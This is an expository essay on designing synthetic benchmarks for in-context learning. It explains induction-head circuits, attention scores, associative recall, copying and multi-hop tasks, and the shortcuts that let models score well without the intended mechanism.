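# Designing synthetic benchmarks for in-context learning: what each task isolates and what its shortcuts let through

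## What in-context learning and induction heads are

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to improve its predictions using information in the input sequence, without changing its weights. For example, a few English words followed by their French translations can be enough for a large language model to translate more words correctly. It is hard to determine how this happens in a network with billions of weights trained on uncontrolled text, so researchers also generate artificial sequences by a known rule, train small models on them, and examine what computation the models have learned. Such a dataset, together with a way of scoring answers, is a synthetic benchmark.

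Many of these benchmarks target one mechanism, a pair of components that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it.

### Two senses of the term

People measure in-context learning in two ways, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares. The first is few-shot performance, where researchers put several solved instances of a task in the prompt and score the model's answer to a new one. The second uses the model's loss on ordinary text instead of its performance on a task. The loss for each token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token in advance. Loss falls as the context grows, and the size of the fall measures how much the model uses the context.

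In-context learning in the second sense is usually measured as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, so the sign needs checking. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues trained, this difference stayed below 0.15 nats early on, then rose to about 0.4 over a short period of training and stayed there. Nats are based on the natural logarithm, so a difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token, as a geometric average, about one and a half times as high a probability at position 500 as at position 50.

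Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, call the loss difference and few-shot accuracy "related but distinct measurements", and there is good evidence that one can worsen while the other barely changes. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter language model but left out of its training loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. This removed most of the incentive to copy. The loss difference, which jumps in an ordinary model, got worse over training. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers the model could not simply extract from the prompt, average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. The loss difference therefore seems to have measured mostly copying.

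The loss difference also compares a model only with itself. One of the models that Kapl and colleagues tested, which reuses the same layers several times, gained more from context than a standard model of equal depth but still predicted worse at the end of the sequence, because it had started with a higher loss. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, a study of which model components each measure depends on, sensibly uses few-shot accuracy as its main measure and reports the loss difference beside it.

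### In-weights learning

Both senses of in-context learning contrast with in-weights learning, in which a model answers from associations stored in its weights during training. A model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" in a text that has not yet mentioned Obama is using its weights. Often the model could make the same prediction from either the context or its weights, in which case a correct answer doesn't show which one it used. Telling them apart requires inputs on which only one of them can succeed.

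*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a small experiment that tests in-context and in-weights learning separately during training. Each training sequence has four pairs of tokens followed by a query token, and the vocabulary includes 16 common and 64 rare tokens. In the in-context test, every token is rare, and the model can find the query's partner only by looking at the pair shown in the context. In the in-weights test, every token is common and the correct pair is missing from the context, so the model can use only the statistics it stored during training. A model can pass both tests or just one, and the result may depend on when in training it is tested. In-context learning can emerge and then fade as training continues, as Chan, Chen and colleagues discuss in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024).

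### The two-head circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the sequence, and each layer adds something to these vectors. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query vector; at that position and every earlier one it computes a key vector and a value vector. The better a key vector matches the query vector, the more weight the head puts on that position. The weights add up to one, and the head adds the correspondingly weighted average of the value vectors, after a linear transformation, to the position it started from. Query and key vectors thus settle where the information comes from, while value vectors settle what moves. (In recall tasks "key", "value" and "query" have a different meaning: the cue shown in the context, the item paired with it,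 and the cue asked about at the end. The word "vector" marks the attention sense here.)

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed a two-layer, attention-only transformer and found two kinds of head that work together. For example, given the sequence A B C D A, the model has to predict the sixth token.

The first layer contains a previous-token head. At position 2, which holds B, the head's query vector encodes the position and best matches the key vector for position 1. The head reads the token there, A, and writes it into the vector at position 2, which now encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. In the circuit described in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the head remaps A as it copies it, which keeps "preceded by A" distinct from "is A". The head does the same at every position, so the vector at position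 3 encodes that the previous token was B.

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, it forms its query vector from the current token, A. Its key vectors come from what the previous-token head wrote, so it compares the current token with the predecessor of each earlier token. Position 2 matches, so the head attends to it and copies its token, B, into position 5, which raises the model's score for B as the next token. This match-and-copy mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by running the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which was very unlike the model's training text.

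Papers use the term "induction head" differently. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses it for the function computed, while *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the pair of heads. Olsson and colleagues define it by behaviour, as a head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more likely as output. Below, it means the later of the two heads.

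### Why two layers

The induction head has to attend to B at position 2 because A came before it at position 1. Muşat and colleagues note that B and the second A initially have no information in common. Information about A must reach B's position before the induction head's layer, because a head's key vectors cannot include the output of another head in the same layer.

A single layer can instead learn that B tends to follow A, and copy B after A if B has appeared anywhere earlier in the context. Elhage and colleagues found many examples of this in one-layer models. It is a primitive form of in-context learning, but it relies on stored statistics about which tokens go together, and these don't help when the tokens are random.

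*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the sequence to solve the task, defined as returning the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. The proof uses sequences in which k arbitrary bits alternate with markers. All the markers are 0 except for a single question mark, and a second question mark ends the sequence, so the right answer is the bit after the first question mark. In a one-layer model, what the bits contribute to each head's average at the final position is the same wherever the first question mark stands. The heads therefore compress the k bits into a few numbers without regard to which bit will be needed, and since any of them may be, those numbers together have to hold all k. This means that the number of heads, times the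 vector dimension, times the bits of numerical precision, must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension are enough, and only the precision has to grow, as the logarithm of the length.

This result describes how the required model size grows with sequence length, and it does not rule out a large one-layer model solving the task on short sequences. It also assumes standard attention. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key vector became a learned mixture of the key vectors at its own position and the previous one. This removes the need for a separate previous-token head, and one-layer models with the change developed the improvement in loss that ordinary one-layer models lack.

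*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another two-layer circuit, which outputs the same B without a previous-token head. The first-layer head finds the earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The second-layer head uses this position as its query and attends to the token after it.

### Two attention scores

Each head in the standard circuit should attend to a known position, so we can check for the head by measuring how much attention weight it puts there. Let a(t, s) be the weight that a head at position t puts on position s. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) defines the scores as follows.

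The previous-token score is the average of a(t, t−1) over all positions from the second onward. It is 1 for a head that always puts all its attention on the previous token.

The induction score is measured on a sequence of K random tokens followed by an exact repeat. It is the average of a(K+t, t+1) for t from 1 to K. In the sequence 7 3 9 7 3 9, for instance, a perfect induction head at the second 7 puts all its weight on the first 3. Şahin and colleagues use practically the same quantity and call it the "prefix-matching score". Olsson and colleagues explain that the tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a head that merely attends to plausible next words could be mistaken for an induction head.

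Neither score starts at zero, because an untrained head spreads its attention about evenly over the earlier positions. On short sequences, this alone can produce a sizable score. With eight context tokens and a query, even attention gives a previous-token score of about 0.34. About two thirds of that comes from the second, third and fourth positions, which have at most three positions before them. The induction score for eight repeated tokens starts at about 0.09. A score of 0.3 would thus be no sign of previous-token attention but a clear sign of induction attention. In the two-layer models that Gonon and colleagues trained, the best head's score on each measure rose from roughly these levels to nearly 1, just as the loss fell. One-layer models never solved the task, but their scores also rose somewhat, which hints that attention weights alone are not enough to identify the mechanism.

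Models without attention have no such weights to inspect. State-space models, the main family of this kind in the benchmarks, compress the past into a state of fixed size, so they must store the pair A B before there is any sign that A will appear again. The size of the state limits how many pairs they can recall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured a similar limit in a closely related family.

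### Retrieval or memory

Accuracy on ordinary text can't show whether a model is using match-and-copy, though models presumably do use it there. Gonon and colleagues give the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny ...", where the natural next word is "Susie". A model may match the second "Granny" to the first and copy the word that followed. It may also have seen "Granny Susie" often enough in training to have stored the pair, in which case it didn't need the first sentence. Or it may use the one-layer trick, picking "Susie" from the context because names tend to follow "Granny". All three methods produce the same word and therefore the same accuracy.

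One way to narrow this down is to keep only pairs that are rare in the training data, which a model is less likely to have memorised, though it still could have. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, point out that nobody knows which tokens in raw text require recall, and that a model may well have memorised a common pair like "of the". They counted tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same context but at most 1,250 times in training. These made up 6.4% of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of English text. Lindqvist and Orvieto, using a similar threshold on another corpus, found only 1.7%. Şahin and colleagues set no condition on rarity and found that 31.7% of tokens in the Pile complete a pair already seen in the context. The set-ups differ, so the comparison with 6.4% is rough, but it suggests that a model could plausibly predict most repeated pairs from memory.

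Another approach is to edit the text so that it contradicts the model's memory. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in documents that accompany trivia questions and checked whether a transformer would give the replacement. It did so in 16.4% of cases when they asked the original question, and in 73.8% when they instead prompted it with the four words just before the answer in the document. How often the model follows the context therefore depends heavily on the prompt. Some of the failures are surely ordinary mistakes rather than answers recalled from memory.

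An artificial task can prevent a model from relying on stored answers. If the designer draws keys and values independently for every sequence, "Granny" is paired with "Susie" in one sequence and with some other token in the next, so there is no lasting association to learn. Such tasks also need little compute. A typical training run in Gonon and colleagues' experiments takes about a minute on one consumer graphics card. However, independent pairing does not by itself force a model to learn a general match-and-copy rule, because if the same few tokens serve as cues in every sequence, the model can memorise those cues and copy only after them.

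## Specifying the mechanism and the strategies that could replace it

A task isolates a mechanism if every strategy that lacks the mechanism scores measurably lower than one that has it. The smallest difference that can be measured depends on the number of test sequences. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses 256 sequences at each difficulty level of its synthetic recall test for language-model architectures, so the standard error is about three percentage points near 50% accuracy. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 test sequences for each of its 16 synthetic tasks, which reduces the standard error to below one point.

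No task strictly meets the definition, because a table listing the answer to every possible sequence would score 100%. In practice, the designer allows too many possible sequences for any model to store.

Two mechanisms that give the same answers get the same score on any amount of data, so accuracy can at best isolate the match-and-copy operation, not the two-head circuit that usually performs it in transformers. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers store information about each key at the position of its value, as the two-head circuit does. Mamba, a state-space model, reached 91% accuracy on the same task while mostly performing the whole operation in one layer.

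The definition applies separately to training data and test data. If the training data isolate the mechanism, the model has no other way to reach a low loss. If only the test data do, the model may learn a shortcut in training, but the shortcut will fail on the test.

### Two templates

Most of these tasks follow one of two templates, which Gonon and colleagues write out. In the match-and-copy template, the model sees a context and a query, and outputs the successor of the token that the query matches:

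e₁, …, e_T, e → e_{m+1}, where e matches e_m and the position m is unknown.

In the function-learning template, the model sees examples of a function f, which changes with every sequence, and applies it to a new input:

x₁, f(x₁), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), x → f(x).

Here f may be a linear function, a classifier, a Markov rule or a Boolean function. The new x may not match any earlier one, so the model may have to interpolate. Suppose f(x) = 2x and the examples include x = 1 and x = 3. For x = 2.8 the right answer is 5.6, while copying the answer of the nearest example gives 6. When the examples are close together, this error is small, so match-and-copy is a shortcut in a task meant to test whether a model can infer f.

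Associative recall fits both the match-and-copy and function-learning templates, since a set of key–value pairs is a function defined only on the keys shown. Gonon and colleagues classify the original 2014 version as match-and-copy, because any context token could be the match, and recent versions as function learning.

### Design choices and the shortcuts they affect

Discrete tokens come from a finite vocabulary, so a model can store the ones that serve as cues. The sequences in *Birth of a Transformer* imitate the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that each of a few trigger characters is always followed by an output character chosen anew for each sequence. When the triggers stayed the same throughout training, a two-layer transformer correctly predicted over 99% of these outputs after their first occurrence, but its induction head was active only on those triggers. When the triggers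 changed with each sequence, the head was active on every repeated character, but accuracy was lower, at 95%. The "induction head" task in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) always uses the same special token as the cue, so a model can solve it by storing whatever follows that token, without comparing any two tokens.

Gonon and colleagues use Gaussian vectors as tokens in their task, partly because tokens drawn afresh from a continuous distribution leave no finite set of cues for a model to memorize. But the way a task signals which token matches the query can create another shortcut. In an earlier regression task they discuss, the token to retrieve has a different mean from the rest, so a model can find it without using the query.

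A model can also find the answer from its position, without matching the trigger. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) uses sequences in which a trigger appears twice, each time after ℓ irrelevant tokens, and the model has to repeat the token that followed the first trigger. If ℓ = 4, the first trigger is at position 5, the answer at 6 and the second trigger at 11. In general, if the second trigger is at position T, the answer is at (T+1)/2. A model that copies from that position scores 100% in training but fails when the number of irrelevant tokens before each trigger differs, so sequences with unequal numbers make a good test.

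A model may not learn this shortcut even when it works on every training sequence. Kawata and colleagues varied ℓ between sequences, but not within them, and proved that a simplified transformer learns to match tokens if the lengths are diverse enough. The positional rule needs a separate association for each length, whereas sequences of all lengths reinforce the same match between triggers. To measure diversity, they divide the probability of each length by the length itself, then take the largest result as a fraction of the total. A single length gives 1, and ten equally likely lengths from 10 to 19 give 0.14. The model learns to match when this ratio is below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of distinct triggers, so more triggers require more diverse lengths. The proof concerns a one-layer model that receives each token's predecessor as part of its input and takes one gradient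 step on each of two weight matrices. The exact threshold is unlikely to hold elsewhere, but they saw a similar transition under ordinary training.

If the match is exact and each key is a single token, the model only has to test two tokens for equality. In the "fuzzy" recall task of *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), keys and values are one to three tokens long. This is meant to be harder, but it can let a model succeed by matching only part of the key. In the paper's example, the keys "a d" and "d a f" end in different tokens, so matching the last token is enough. To prevent this, the designer has to include keys that share an ending.

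Whether the model copies a successor or a label matters mainly because it changes the number of possible answers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, the model recalls one bit from an array, so guessing scores 50%. If the bits are independent fair coin flips, naming the more common bit scores 69% with a four-bit array and about 53.5% with 128 bits. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem with labelled images in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In many of their training sequences, the query's class appears three times among eight examples, so they made a second class appear three times as well to keep the query's label from being the single most common one.

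Distractors stop a model from treating every non-blank token as relevant. *DART* (2026) describes a recall task that, for this reason, fills unused positions with random tokens instead of zeros. Zuhri and colleagues draw their distractors from a separate vocabulary, which leaves them easy to recognise, but they also put some between a key and its value. The token before a value may then be a distractor, so a plain previous-token head is no longer enough. Distractors placed there change the target mechanism as well as removing a shortcut.

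The most important choice is what to redraw for each sequence. Zuhri and colleagues include one task with a fixed mapping of 10,000 keys to values and several recall tasks with a new mapping in every sequence. Almost all of the 24 architectures they tested did well on the fixed mapping, but their performance differed clearly on the recall tasks. A small programming error can turn the second kind of task into the first. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues pair every key in the vocabulary with a random value, then pick some pairs to show. If the programmer runs the pairing step once and reuses the result for every sequence, the task becomes memorisation, although no individual sequence looks any different.

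Finally, many designers, including Arora, Rathi and colleagues, compute the loss only on the answer, since the keys and values in the context are random and no model can predict them. But the loss can still fall a long way before the model matches any key to its value. Their vocabulary has 8,192 keys and values, with 32 pairs in each sequence. If half the vocabulary are values, a uniform guess over the values has a loss of 8.3 nats. Spreading the probability evenly over the 32 values in the context lowers the loss to 3.5 nats, with an accuracy of only about 3%.

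Scoring several answers per sequence can let a model use some answers to predict others. In an example from *Zoology*, each sequence has five key-value pairs and one query for each key. If the model sees the correct value after each query, as it does in ordinary next-token training, it can rule out the values already used. Guessing among the rest scores 46% on average, compared with 20% for guessing among all five. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a more damaging case, in which a formula relating nearby answers replaced the intended computation and a measurement was withdrawn as a result. It advises looking for such relations in advance and testing at positions where the shortcut and the intended solution give different answers.

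The scoring rule also affects how well shortcuts score. For multi-query recall, Zuhri and colleagues count a sequence as correct only if all 32 answers are right. Simple shortcuts then score close to zero, but a model that gets 97% of individual answers right would score only about 38% if its errors were independent.

### A worked example

Arora, Rathi and colleagues illustrate associative recall with the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the answer is 3. Suppose the four keys are different letters, each value is drawn independently and uniformly from the ten digits, and each key is equally likely to be the query. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) uses the same rules for keys, values and queries, but with one vocabulary for all tokens. With 26 letters, there are about 14 billion possible sequences, so storing a table of whole sequences is infeasible.

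Guessing uniformly among the ten digits is right 10% of the time. Copying a random value from the context has an expected score of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/10 = 32.5%, because the value belongs to the queried pair a quarter of the time and otherwise matches the answer by chance one time in ten. Always copying the latest value, here 1, has the same expected score. A memorised table of letters and digits scores 10%, since the pairs change with every sequence.

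If the last pair supplies the query half the time, answering with the latest value is right in 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10 = 55% of cases. If the queries stay uniform but each pair's value has a 90% chance of coming from a fixed, randomly drawn table and a 10% chance of being a fresh random digit, answering from the memorised table is right in 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 91% of cases.

| Strategy | Original task | Last pair queried half the time | 90% of pairs fixed |
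|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Random value from the context | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Latest value | 32.5% | 55% | 32.5% |
| Memorised table | 10% | 10% | 91% |
| Match-and-copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Better shortcuts than these four exist. In the original task, giving the most common value in the context scores 38%, because values sometimes repeat. Requiring four different values would reduce this to 25%. Shortcuts can also be combined. In the version with fixed pairs, a model can use the table when the stored value appears in the context and otherwise pick a context value at random. This scores about 93%, so match-and-copy can add only about seven points. Scoring the fresh pairs separately restores most of the gap. A later section covers how to check a full dataset for such strategies.

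A model may also have only part of the mechanism. If it can match the query against only the last two pairs, and otherwise picks one of the other two values, it scores 77.5% on the original task. This is a realistic possibility, since Arora and colleagues found signs in *Zoology* that gated convolutions, a family of models without attention, learn to recall over some distances and not others.

### Aims that compete

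Besides ruling out shortcuts, a designer may want a task that resembles language, reliably makes the circuit emerge, clearly separates architectures, and is easy to analyze mathematically. It is hard to meet all of these goals at once.

A highly simplified task can miss what matters in language. Older recall tests had one query at a fixed position and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Gated convolutions solved them but did worse than attention on real text, and Arora and colleagues traced 82% of that gap to rare pairs repeated in the context. Their multi-query task has a larger vocabulary and varied distances, and it reveals the weakness. But language also contains many pairs that a model can memorise during training, so a task that imitates language closely again lets the model answer from memory instead of from the context.

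Findings about architectures can also change with the task. Arora, Rathi and colleagues wrote a grammar-based version of recall in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. Without its short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it, Mamba failed at plain recall but learned the grammar version.

A task that separates architectures tends to stop doing so, because people design new architectures to pass it. Fu and colleagues designed a state-space layer, H3, with associative recall in mind. It scored 99.8% on that task, where two earlier state-space models scored 86% and 78% and chance was 25%. H3 was later among the models that trailed attention in *Zoology*.

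A task that reliably produces the circuit is useful for studying how it forms, but doesn't show that the circuit matters. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into ordinary training text and concluded that "eliciting a mechanism is not the same as making it load-bearing". Mathematical analysis usually requires a drastically simplified model. Muşat and colleagues use two attention layers with one head each and nothing else. Kawata and colleagues supply each token's predecessor as an input, so their proof can't explain how a previous-token head forms.

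Gonon and colleagues compare their task with earlier ones in a table, from which these rows come:

| Task | Match signal | Architectures | Two-head circuit | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query recall (Arora and colleagues, *Zoology*) | Equality | Transformers ahead | Not studied | Existence of a solution |
| Associative recall (Fu and colleagues) | Equality | New architecture closes the gap | Not studied | None |
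| Trigger characters (*Birth of a Transformer*) | Equality | Not compared | Observed, not robust | Existence of a solution |
| Labelled images (Chan, Santoro and colleagues) | Mixed | Transformers ahead | Observed, not robust | None |
| Gaussian vectors (Gonon and colleagues) | Correlation | Transformers ahead | Observed, robust | Training dynamics |

Their own task comes out best, unsurprisingly, since they chose the columns to show what it combines. They call the table "a navigational aid rather than a definitive taxonomy" and warn that each column compresses many differences. Some entries do look too brief. *Birth of a Transformer*, for instance, not only shows that a solution exists but also analyses how a few gradient steps could produce the circuit. An entry of "not studied" doesn't count against a task, and Arora, Rathi and colleagues have since found the expected mechanism in transformers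 trained on single-query recall. The table also has no column for how closely a task resembles language, where Gaussian vectors would presumably do worst.

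## Copying and associative recall with discrete tokens

The simplest test of match-and-copy repeats a block of random tokens, as in 7 3 9 1 7 3 9, where the next token is 1. Researchers measure the induction score on such sequences, usually in a model trained on other data. Such a model can't have learned the block length in training, so it has to match tokens to locate the one to copy.

Training on repeated blocks is riskier, because a model can learn the spacing between repeats instead of learning to match letters. Suppose every training sequence is a random six-letter block written four times, such as ABCDEF ABCDEF ABCDEF ABCDEF. From the seventh letter on, each letter equals the one six places before it, so a single attention head can produce it by always looking back the same distance, without comparing any letters. This rule also fits the data better than match-and-copy. It predicts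 the seventh letter, which match-and-copy can't do because the F before it has no earlier occurrence to match. And if the letters are drawn independently, 46% of blocks contain some letter twice, so matching on one letter can lead to two places in the block.

Drawing a new block length for every sequence removes the fixed spacing between repeats. A model trained on a fixed block length can still be tested with a 12-letter block. After ABCDEFGHIJKL A, match-and-copy gives B, while the six-place rule gives H, the letter six positions before the one being predicted.

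### From lists to keys and values

An early version of associative recall comes from Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*. The context is a list of two to six items, each made of three random six-bit vectors. The query repeats one item, and the model has to output the item that came next:

w | x | y | z ‖ x → y

So every item can be both a key and a value. But short lists require little matching. The query can't be the last item, since nothing follows it, so a list of two has only one possible answer. If all lengths from two to six are equally common, a random guess among the possible answers is right 46% of the time.

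Graves and colleagues' network, which can read and write a separate memory, learned the task in about 30,000 sequences. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, still made errors after a million. One version of the memory network stayed nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest in training, which is good evidence that it had learned to match. It stored a compressed copy of each item, found the copy that matched the query, and then moved one place on. The two-head circuit shifts first and then matches.

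Later designers of state-space models used separate keys and values, as in A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 C, where the answer is 6. This is a purer test of matching, but the older versions used fewer than 50 tokens, which limits how much a model has to remember. With 25 possible keys and 25 possible values, a table that holds one value for every key takes 25 × log₂ 25, or about 116 bits, however long the context is.

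The task also allows a shortcut because the value always comes directly after its key. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found that a one-layer transformer scored no better than chance on a harder version of the task, but solved it once they added a simple convolution. The convolution can replace the previous-token head, so a high score from a model with short convolutions doesn't show that its attention layers work together as in the two-head circuit.

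The harder version is the multi-query associative recall that Arora and colleagues introduced in *Zoology*. It asks for several keys from the same context:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The experiments used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Two-layer attention models with 64 dimensions solved the task at every length. For gated convolutions, the number of dimensions needed grew at least in proportion to the sequence length.

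Arora and colleagues attribute this to the varying distances between queries and keys. In the sample, A recurs after 10 places and B after 16. Attention selects positions using the tokens themselves. A convolution combines tokens at distances fixed in advance by its weights, so with many queries it has to cover many distances at once. When they made the convolution's filters depend on the input, the number of dimensions it needed grew much more slowly, which supports the explanation.

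### How much a fixed-size state has to hold

A fixed-size state limits how much a model can recall, and the limit can be calculated. Suppose the context contains n pairs with different keys, each value is equally likely to be any of V tokens, and the model must then give the value for every key. There are Vⁿ possible lists of values. A state of b bits can take only 2ᵇ forms, so the model can answer every query correctly for at most 2ᵇ of those lists. Perfect recall therefore needs at least n × log₂ V bits. With 4,096 possible values, each pair needs 12 bits, so 64 pairs need 768 bits and 4,096 pairs need 49,152. A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps vectors for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the context.

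A single query at the end leaves this requirement unchanged, since any key could be queried, but it makes a shortfall harder to see. A state that holds 32 of 64 pairs answers one random query correctly about half the time, and in those cases it can't be distinguished from a state that holds all 64. If the same state is queried on all 64 keys, it almost never gets a whole sequence right. With many queries, every training sequence also penalises the model for each pair it has dropped. The average accuracy per answer is about the same either way, so a benchmark should also report how often all the answers in a sequence are right.

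Putting the query before the context reduces the memory needed, because the model can ignore everything that doesn't match. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders in a task where the query is a short run of tokens and the answer is what follows it. They trained models on sequences of up to 30 tokens and tested them on longer ones. State-space and other recurrent models did poorly when the query came last and perfectly when it came first. A task with the query first therefore tests how well a model selects information, but gives little evidence of how much it can store.

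The bit count is only a minimum, and models can fail even when their state holds far more bits. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, tested small two-layer models on up to 4,096 pairs. One was a gated DeltaNet with a state matrix of 64 by 128 numbers in each layer. At 16 bits per number, the two layers could hold about 262,000 bits, more than five times the 49,152 bits needed, but recall still broke down when there were too many pairs. The pairs probably interfered with one another, because the model writes them all into the same matrix. At most 64 key vectors of 64 dimensions can be at right angles to one another, so further pairs overlap with earlier ones. Standard transformers of the same size solved the task almost perfectly at 4,096 pairs, though only after training that increased the number of pairs step by step.

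### Copying whole strings

In string copying, the model has to repeat the entire context. For example, after "k f r a k" and a copy marker, it has to output "k f r a k". The task tests how much the model can store and how well it handles long strings. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a model whose state has fewer than L × log₂ D − 1 bits gets more than half of all random strings wrong, where L is the length of the string and D is the size of the alphabet. For 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, this is about 1,400 bits, or forty-four 32-bit numbers.

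The state-space models in these experiments had far larger states, so this limit can't explain the results. Transformers still needed only about a hundredth as many examples as the state-space models to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. In another experiment, models trained on strings of up to 50 letters. The recurrent models' accuracy fell to zero almost immediately beyond that length, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. A string counted as correct only if every letter was right, which makes the failures look more abrupt than they are.

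A model can copy a string in two ways, and we can't tell from a high score which one it used. It can keep track of its position, since every letter's copy appears at the same distance from the original. Or it can match its last few output letters against the context and copy the letter that came next. Matching on one letter is not enough, because each of the 26 letters appears about 12 times in a random string of 300. Jelassi and colleagues show that a random string contains the same run of n letters twice with probability at most L²/Dⁿ, where L is the string's length and D is the size of the alphabet. For 300 letters, the bound is 20% when n is four and 0.8% when n is five.

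To find out which method a transformer had learned, they repeated a run of tokens within each test string, usually with a different token after each occurrence. This should not affect a model that copies by position, but one that matches content may continue from the wrong place. The transformer's accuracy held steady for runs of up to four tokens and fell for runs of five or more, so it had apparently learned to match about five tokens at a time.

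*Neural Turing Machines* also includes a copying task, but there the network receives no input while it writes its answer, so it can't find its place by matching its own output against the context. The trained network instead went back to the start of its memory and stepped forward one location at a time. Success on one of these two copying tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the other.

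### Recall and language-model loss

In 2023, recall seemed to account for most of the difference in language modeling performance between attention and its alternatives. Arora and colleagues traced an average of 82% of the difference, across several models, to rare repeated pairs. The 158-million-parameter Hyena, a gated convolution, had a loss on these pairs 0.84 nats higher than a transformer's. Since the pairs make up 6.4% of tokens, they contribute about 0.05 nats to the difference in overall loss, which is all of it. For a convolution without gating, the share was only about 40%.

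In a stronger test, they took a gated convolution with a perplexity of 12.90 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) and added attention in three layers, but only at tokens that had already appeared in the context. Perplexity fell to 11.06, close to the transformer's 11.01, compared with 12.13 when they added attention at randomly chosen tokens. Better recall therefore reduced the loss of these models, though this doesn't mean that scores on the synthetic task predict loss in general. Okpekpe and Orvieto later showed that part of the gap on the synthetic task came from badly chosen learning rates.

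More recent architectures can match or beat transformers on loss and still be worse at recall. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at a given size. But when the models had to look up a number in a phone book of 70 or more names, the smallest Pythia tested, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

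Brösamle found the same pattern in models trained on web text. Gated DeltaNet had a lower loss than the standard transformer at all six sizes, with 2.492 against 2.506 nats at the largest, although it had slightly more parameters. Yet it made much less use of rare pairs that had appeared long before. An earlier occurrence 8,000 to 16,000 tokens back lowered gated DeltaNet's loss by only 0.7 nats, compared with 2.1 nats for Brösamle's own architecture, even though the latter had the highest overall loss of the three.

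Overall loss is probably insensitive to this kind of recall because the cases are rare. Brösamle's test text had 117,588 suitable pairs at distances of 32 to 64 tokens, but only 740 at 8,000 to 16,000. More training doesn't necessarily improve recall. One of the smaller models trained on five times as much text had a lower loss but worse recall at every distance.

### Several lookups in a row

All the tasks so far need one lookup per answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define a task that chains k of them, in order to test depth. Their example is the string

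b a e b c a b e b d e a

The first hop goes from the final a to the letter after the previous a, which is the b in seventh place. The second hop starts from that b. The previous b is in fourth place and is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c. A model that doesn't keep track of the position reached by the first hop, and uses the latest b in the whole string, would use the b in ninth place and output d.

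Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, with one attention head each, are enough for k hops. Two layers suffice for one hop, three for two or three hops, and six for 16. The number of layers can grow this slowly because all positions work in parallel. Once every position has stored where one hop leads, the next layer can read the result stored at that destination, which gives two hops, and the layer after that can give four. Trained transformers behaved similarly. Models with four layers did well up to four hops, those with five up to eight, and those with six up to 16, the most that Sanford and colleagues tried.

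The evidence that transformers need this much depth is weaker. The proof that depth must grow in proportion to log k applies to models that are narrow compared with k, and it relies on a conjecture about parallel computing. Sanford and colleagues' proof that a one-layer model must grow with the length of the sequence to perform a single lookup needs no such assumption.

An unconditional result also holds for recurrent models, including state-space models. To follow k hops, they need either at least k layers or a width that grows as N/k⁶, where N is the sequence length. This matters only for very long sequences, since k⁶ is about 17 million for 16 hops, while the sequences in the experiments had 100 tokens. Similarly, one-layer transformers that write out intermediate steps need at least k steps unless they are very large. A designer who wants to test depth should therefore require an immediate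 answer.

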